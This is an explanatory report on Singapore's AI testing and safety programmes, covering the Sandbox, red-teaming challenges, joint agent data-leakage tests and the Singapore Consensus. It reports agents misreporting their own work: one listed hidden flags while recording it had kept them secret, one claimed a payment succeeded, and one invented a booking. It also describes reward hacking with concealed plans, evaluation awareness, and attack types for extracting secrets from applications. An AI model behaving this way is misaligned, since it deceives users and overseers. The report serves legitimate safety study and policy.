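The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A company and a tester agree on terms, complete the work within three months and publish a case study. IMDA and the Foundation want to make testing easier to obtain, gather material for future standards and help a market for testing services grow. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay between the company and the tester unless one of them asks to share them, participants can exclude regulators altogether, and no one receives a certificate. These terms make it easier to recruit companies, but they also limit the evidence available to the public.

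By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total appears to include the 17 from the pilot, since the Foundation presented 13 new case studies that month. The newer applications include an agent that helps with hiring and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. To qualify, an application must add to the organisers' knowledge, so the 30 are varied rather than representative of the AI that companies use.

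Testers in the pilot complained that they had no common methods. IMDA responded with a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on large language models. The draft of May 2025 covered four risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. More than 60 companies commented on the draft, and IMDA published the final *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. *Lessons from IMDA's LLM Testing Starter Kit*, by the software company Spritle, lists five risks in the final version, including bias in decisions.

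Testers also asked for accreditation, which would help customers tell good firms from bad ones. Teo announced a programme in May 2026, and the Foundation planned to open it in the third quarter. It will assess a firm's technical skill, finances and track record, and each accreditation will last 12 months. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not certify that the systems a firm tests are safe. Accreditation also does not cover changes made to a system after the test, which is a serious limit when companies update their applications often.

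Singapore is trying to turn these methods into an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The standard is meant to make results reproducible and comparable, so that two testers examining the same system would reach similar conclusions. More than 250 experts were due to attend a meeting in Singapore in April 2026 with the proposal on its agenda, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The project is still at an early stage, and ISO, the international standards body, lists it as a technical specification for which a working group has prepared a draft. The specification covers systems that take in and produce text, so much of what an agent does, such as making a payment, would probably need other tests.

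### The red-teaming challenges

IMDA has also organised two large red-teaming exercises, mainly to find weaknesses that tests in English miss. In November 2024 experts from nine Asian countries tried to make four language models produce harmful stereotypes about groups in their own countries. The models were SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama. Workshops beforehand identified the three kinds of bias that most concerned each country. The experts found over 1,000 prompts that worked, and more than 300 people then took part in an online round, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

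Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reported that a single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the bias incidents, and that nearly 70% of the incidents were in regional languages. The first figure suggests that ordinary users could come across biased answers without much effort. The second is harder to interpret because the share of incidents in a language depends partly on how many prompts people tried in it.

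The second exercise, in January 2026, measured success per attempt. More than 80 experts in AI, security, languages and society came to Singapore from institutes in 14 countries. They had three hours to attack seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a language of their region. Each application held a secret piece of text, and participants scored points by getting the application to reveal it. The applications ran on SEA-LION or on Google's Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four types:

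| Type of attack | How it works | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | Uses wording whose purpose the system fails to recognise | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Token sensitivity | Alters or encodes the text so that filters miss it | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social and cultural bypasses | Appeals to authority, politeness or local customs | 37.56% | 26.26% |
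| Instructional displacement | Presents the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

Every participant extracted at least one secret in each language, but only six people solved all the challenges. IMDA concluded that protection in regional languages is inadequate and that safety training in English will not fix it. The evidence for this is clearest for altered or encoded text, which succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages as in English. Instructional displacement worked almost equally well in both, and social attacks worked better in English. Weaknesses also varied between regional languages. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their Vietnamese prompts did not produce comparable results on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

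IMDA built the applications for a contest, using two fairly small models and secrets that participants knew were there, so the percentages do not measure leak rates for commercial products. Participants faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so what they learned in one half may have helped them in the other.

The same prompt sometimes extracted the secret and sometimes failed, which is the most important finding for ordinary testing. If an attack works on one attempt in five, a tester who tries it five times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time. A company that tests each attack only once or twice could easily conclude that its application is secure.

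## The AI Safety Institute and the Singapore Consensus

AI Verify and the Sandbox help companies test their own products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI) works on the more basic problem of how to test AI reliably. IMDA gave this role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

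The Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022 to develop "trust technologies", such as ways for companies to share data without revealing personal details. IMDA and the National Research Foundation are funding it with S$50 million over five years from October 2022, according to its *About Us* page. The grant predates the centre's AI safety role and also pays for privacy research, projects with companies and the training of 100 specialists, so only part of it goes to AI safety.

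IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the AISI: methods for testing models, safe design and deployment, the risks of AI-generated content, and advice on governance. The AISI also studies how AI affects people, for example by making them emotionally dependent. The functions described in the AISI's *About Us* do not include approving or blocking models. If its researchers found a model dangerous, they could warn the government and publish their findings, but could not keep the model off the market.

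### Joint tests with other countries

The AISI does much of its testing with its counterparts abroad. In late 2024 the institutes of Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States each tested the same 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as a trial run for a new international network of safety institutes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

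The teams also got different results on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, this time without any error to fix. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions. Their score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the British, who both used basic instructions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) concludes that the right amount of such preparation depends on the purpose of the test. Finding out what a model could do in expert hands requires the American method, but the basic one may be more informative about ordinary use.

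GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reported that a second exercise looked at whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The third tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers noticed that agents mishandled data even when nobody was trying to trick them, and Singapore and South Korea decided to study this further.

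For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the two institutes each wrote six realistic office, customer-service or personal tasks. Each then ran all 12 tasks on its own software, ten times for each of three unnamed agents. The agents could use tools such as email, calendars and databases. Another language model played the user and also marked each run against yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data safely.

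In one task, a customer asks about a late laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the company keeps confidential. Two of the agents met all the correctness criteria in every one of Singapore's runs, but also failed at least one safety criterion each time.

In another task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell a customer about the internal risk flags on their account. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and recorded that it had kept them hidden. An agent booking flights reported that a payment had gone through while the website still showed the payment form, and it put both flights in the user's calendar. These cases support IMDA's advice to judge agents by the record of their actions rather than by their own account of them.

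No agent was fully correct and safe across all the tasks. The table shows how often each managed it:

| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The agents did better on individual criteria than these rates suggest. Each agent met at least 74% of the criteria for correctness and 80% of those for safety, so a typical failed run missed only a few. Counting whole runs still makes sense because one leaked password can do serious damage.

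Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results on separately built systems, but the scores in the table are a little more encouraging. Five of the six pairs differ by less than five points, which could be chance, since each figure rests on 52 to 60 runs. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks. Both institutes found that it handled data safely, in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but they disagreed about how often it finished the job. A rule that agents must succeed in half of their runs would pass agent B in one laboratory and fail it in the other.

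An earlier round, with partly different models, produced a much wider gap. The best agent was fully correct and safe in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Human reviewers rechecked a tenth of those runs and disagreed with 18% of the marking model's safety judgements. Such results give some support to the ministry's argument that testing standards are not yet ready to become law.

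### The 2025 Consensus

Better tests are one item on a research agenda that Singapore has helped to assemble. On 26 April 2025 it hosted the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE), where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed which technical problems most need work. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and two IMDA officials, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, coordinated the writing of the resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). It sorts the research into three areas.

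**Assessment** means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. One open problem is how outsiders can examine a company's model without either side revealing secrets. Ideally, the auditor would never see the model's parameters, which are valuable and easy to copy, and the company would not learn which tests the auditor ran, so it could not train the model to pass them. Researchers know that such systems are possible, but they still have to build efficient ones and work out how much access each kind of test requires.

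**Development** covers building a system that does what people want. A central difficulty is that a model may follow its instructions literally but miss their purpose. In one case, a model meant to write working code found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to plan such shortcuts, it learned to hide its plans. Researchers therefore need better ways to specify what they want and to find loopholes before a model does.

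**Control** means watching a system once it is in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Some of this resembles ordinary computer security. The harder question is how people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, can supervise a system more capable than they are.

### What rivals can share

The Singapore Consensus also argues that competing companies and countries have reason to cooperate on some safety research, in "areas of mutual interest" where developers would gain by sharing what they know. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash makes people nervous about flying in general. Similarly, a serious AI accident could turn the public against every developer, while a shared standard for measuring risk gives none of them much of an advantage.

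This is convincing for incident reports and agreed danger thresholds, but weaker where safety research also makes a model more capable. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model could help with a cyberattack. Its testers refine their instructions and add tools until they have seen the best the model can do. This makes the assessment more reliable, but it also teaches the testers how to get more out of the model, much as the Americans did when their instructions raised Llama's reading score. A rival could use the same methods to improve its product.

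*The Singapore Consensus* partly allows for this. It suggests that a company may want to warn others that a new system could be misused, and that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. But if a company shares only its findings, its rivals have to trust those findings or repeat the work.

Agents raise a similar difficulty. According to the 2026 edition, doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to their adoption. A company that found a way to stop outsiders from hijacking its agents would therefore have something very valuable to sell and a strong reason to keep the method secret. The aviation comparison also leaves out that governments investigate serious air accidents whether or not the manufacturer wants to share information.

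The definition became more modest between 2025 and 2026, changing from areas where sharing would be in developers' own interest to areas where working together carries little risk.

### The 2026 edition

The second ISE took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants. They came from 13 countries according to the new edition, published in July, or 12 according to the Government of Singapore. The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area, whereas the 2025 edition covered it briefly in the chapter on control. The contributors made this change because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience includes patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and pooling reports of incidents.

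The edition also sets new priorities in response to the previous year's events. The first is misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. New models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which helps defenders only if they can fix the vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

Another priority is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Singapore Consensus estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can add safeguards to a closed model or cut off a user who abuses it, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The suggested research includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because information a model never learned is harder to extract from it. The issue matters particularly to Singapore because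 SEA-LION is an open model built on other open models.

The third is evaluation awareness, the ability of some models to recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not consider its tests reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with human intentions. In a smaller example from the Korean test, an agent that could not open a booking website decided that it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up a reservation. The contributors also worry that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes it harder for people to check whether the supervision works.

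A companion report covers the management of agents. It is based on contributions from companies, academic research and rules or guidance from several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, and it sets out ten principles:

| Stage | Principle | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give the agent only the access it needs |
| | Traceable identity | Make it possible to tell which agent acted, and for whom |
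| | Auditability | Keep records that others can check |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Test the agent before relying on it |
| | Adversarial resilience | Prepare it for attempts to manipulate it |
| | Multi-agent stability | Prevent failures that arise when agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Check its behaviour while it works |
| | Interruptibility | Be able to stop it |
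| | Legibility | Make its behaviour understandable to people |
| | Human oversight | Keep people in charge of important decisions |

Much of this also appears in IMDA's agent framework, but the companion report adds an assessment of how ready each principle is to be put into practice. Companies already have workable tools for some of them, but managing groups of agents, and agents assembled from many suppliers' parts, still requires research. Like the framework, the ten principles are not binding.

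### What the contributors agreed to

A committee of eight researchers wrote the first draft in 2025, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They sent it to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

The 2026 contributors also report broad agreement about which problems matter but acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to rank them, so the "priorities" are not an agreed ranking. A summary for policymakers lists the most urgent work in each of seven areas, which comes to more than 30 research directions. A foundation that could fund only three would need other guidance to choose among them.

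Both editions leave out AI policy research, for good reasons. American and Chinese scientists can agree that nobody knows how to remove dangerous knowledge from an open model, even if their governments would never agree on whether to restrict such models. Company researchers can also contribute more freely when nothing they say will become an obligation. The lists of contributors suggest that this works. The 2025 list included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and Chinese universities and research institutes, but nobody from a large Chinese AI company. The 2026 list has people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei alongside the American companies.

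The Singapore Consensus can be criticised as a list of research problems that will change little without funding or duties attached. Its contributors largely concede this. They write that existing methods could have prevented some recent incidents, but that market incentives were not enough to make companies use them. They also doubt that a lack of scientific progress is the main obstacle to managing AI risks. If they are right, another research agenda is not what is most needed, and the Consensus leaves out the rules that might help. Their one request to policymakers is to make developers report more about their systems so that researchers have something to study.

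There is little evidence so far that the Consensus has changed what anyone does. The Government of Singapore describes it as internationally cited, but citations do not show that laboratories changed their plans or that funders moved money. In January 2026 the government named responsible AI as a priority for its public research spending, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). That fits the Consensus, but Singapore had been promoting responsible AI since 2019 and might well have set this priority anyway. The clearest sign of success is that people came back for a second meeting and Chinese companies joined them.

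### Diplomacy

Singapore sees value in simply bringing these people together, because it wants to be a trusted hub where rivals can still talk. It takes a similar approach in its own region, where it chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The group has produced a guide to AI governance and ethics and later extended it to generative AI. The guide gives organisations practical advice and is meant to keep national approaches compatible. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, expresses the hope that the Consensus will give countries in the region a common language for working on research and regulation.

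Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. It plans to go beyond "frameworks and playbooks" and help its neighbours build skills and use AI. This would address a weakness of the guide, since a country with few AI engineers can adopt the text and still be unable to test a model.

Singapore also works with individual governments. In November 2024 it agreed with the United Kingdom to cooperate on safety research, international norms, testing and exchanges between their institutes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. The same month it signed an arrangement linking its AISI with the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) reported. It also has AI partnerships with the United States, China, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Besides the Korean test, the AISI has translated safety benchmarks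 with Japan's institute and studied with Canada's whether language models grade answers consistently across languages.

Singapore may find it harder to work with everyone as the large powers set up their own organisations. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and invited Singapore to take part. The United States leads an AI coalition called Pax Silica. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported in September that ASEAN had no position on either, and that Singapore would consider China's invitation alongside its wider relations with China and its other international engagements. Scientists can attend an ISE without committing their governments, but joining China's organisation, or declining to, would be a decision by Singapore as a state.
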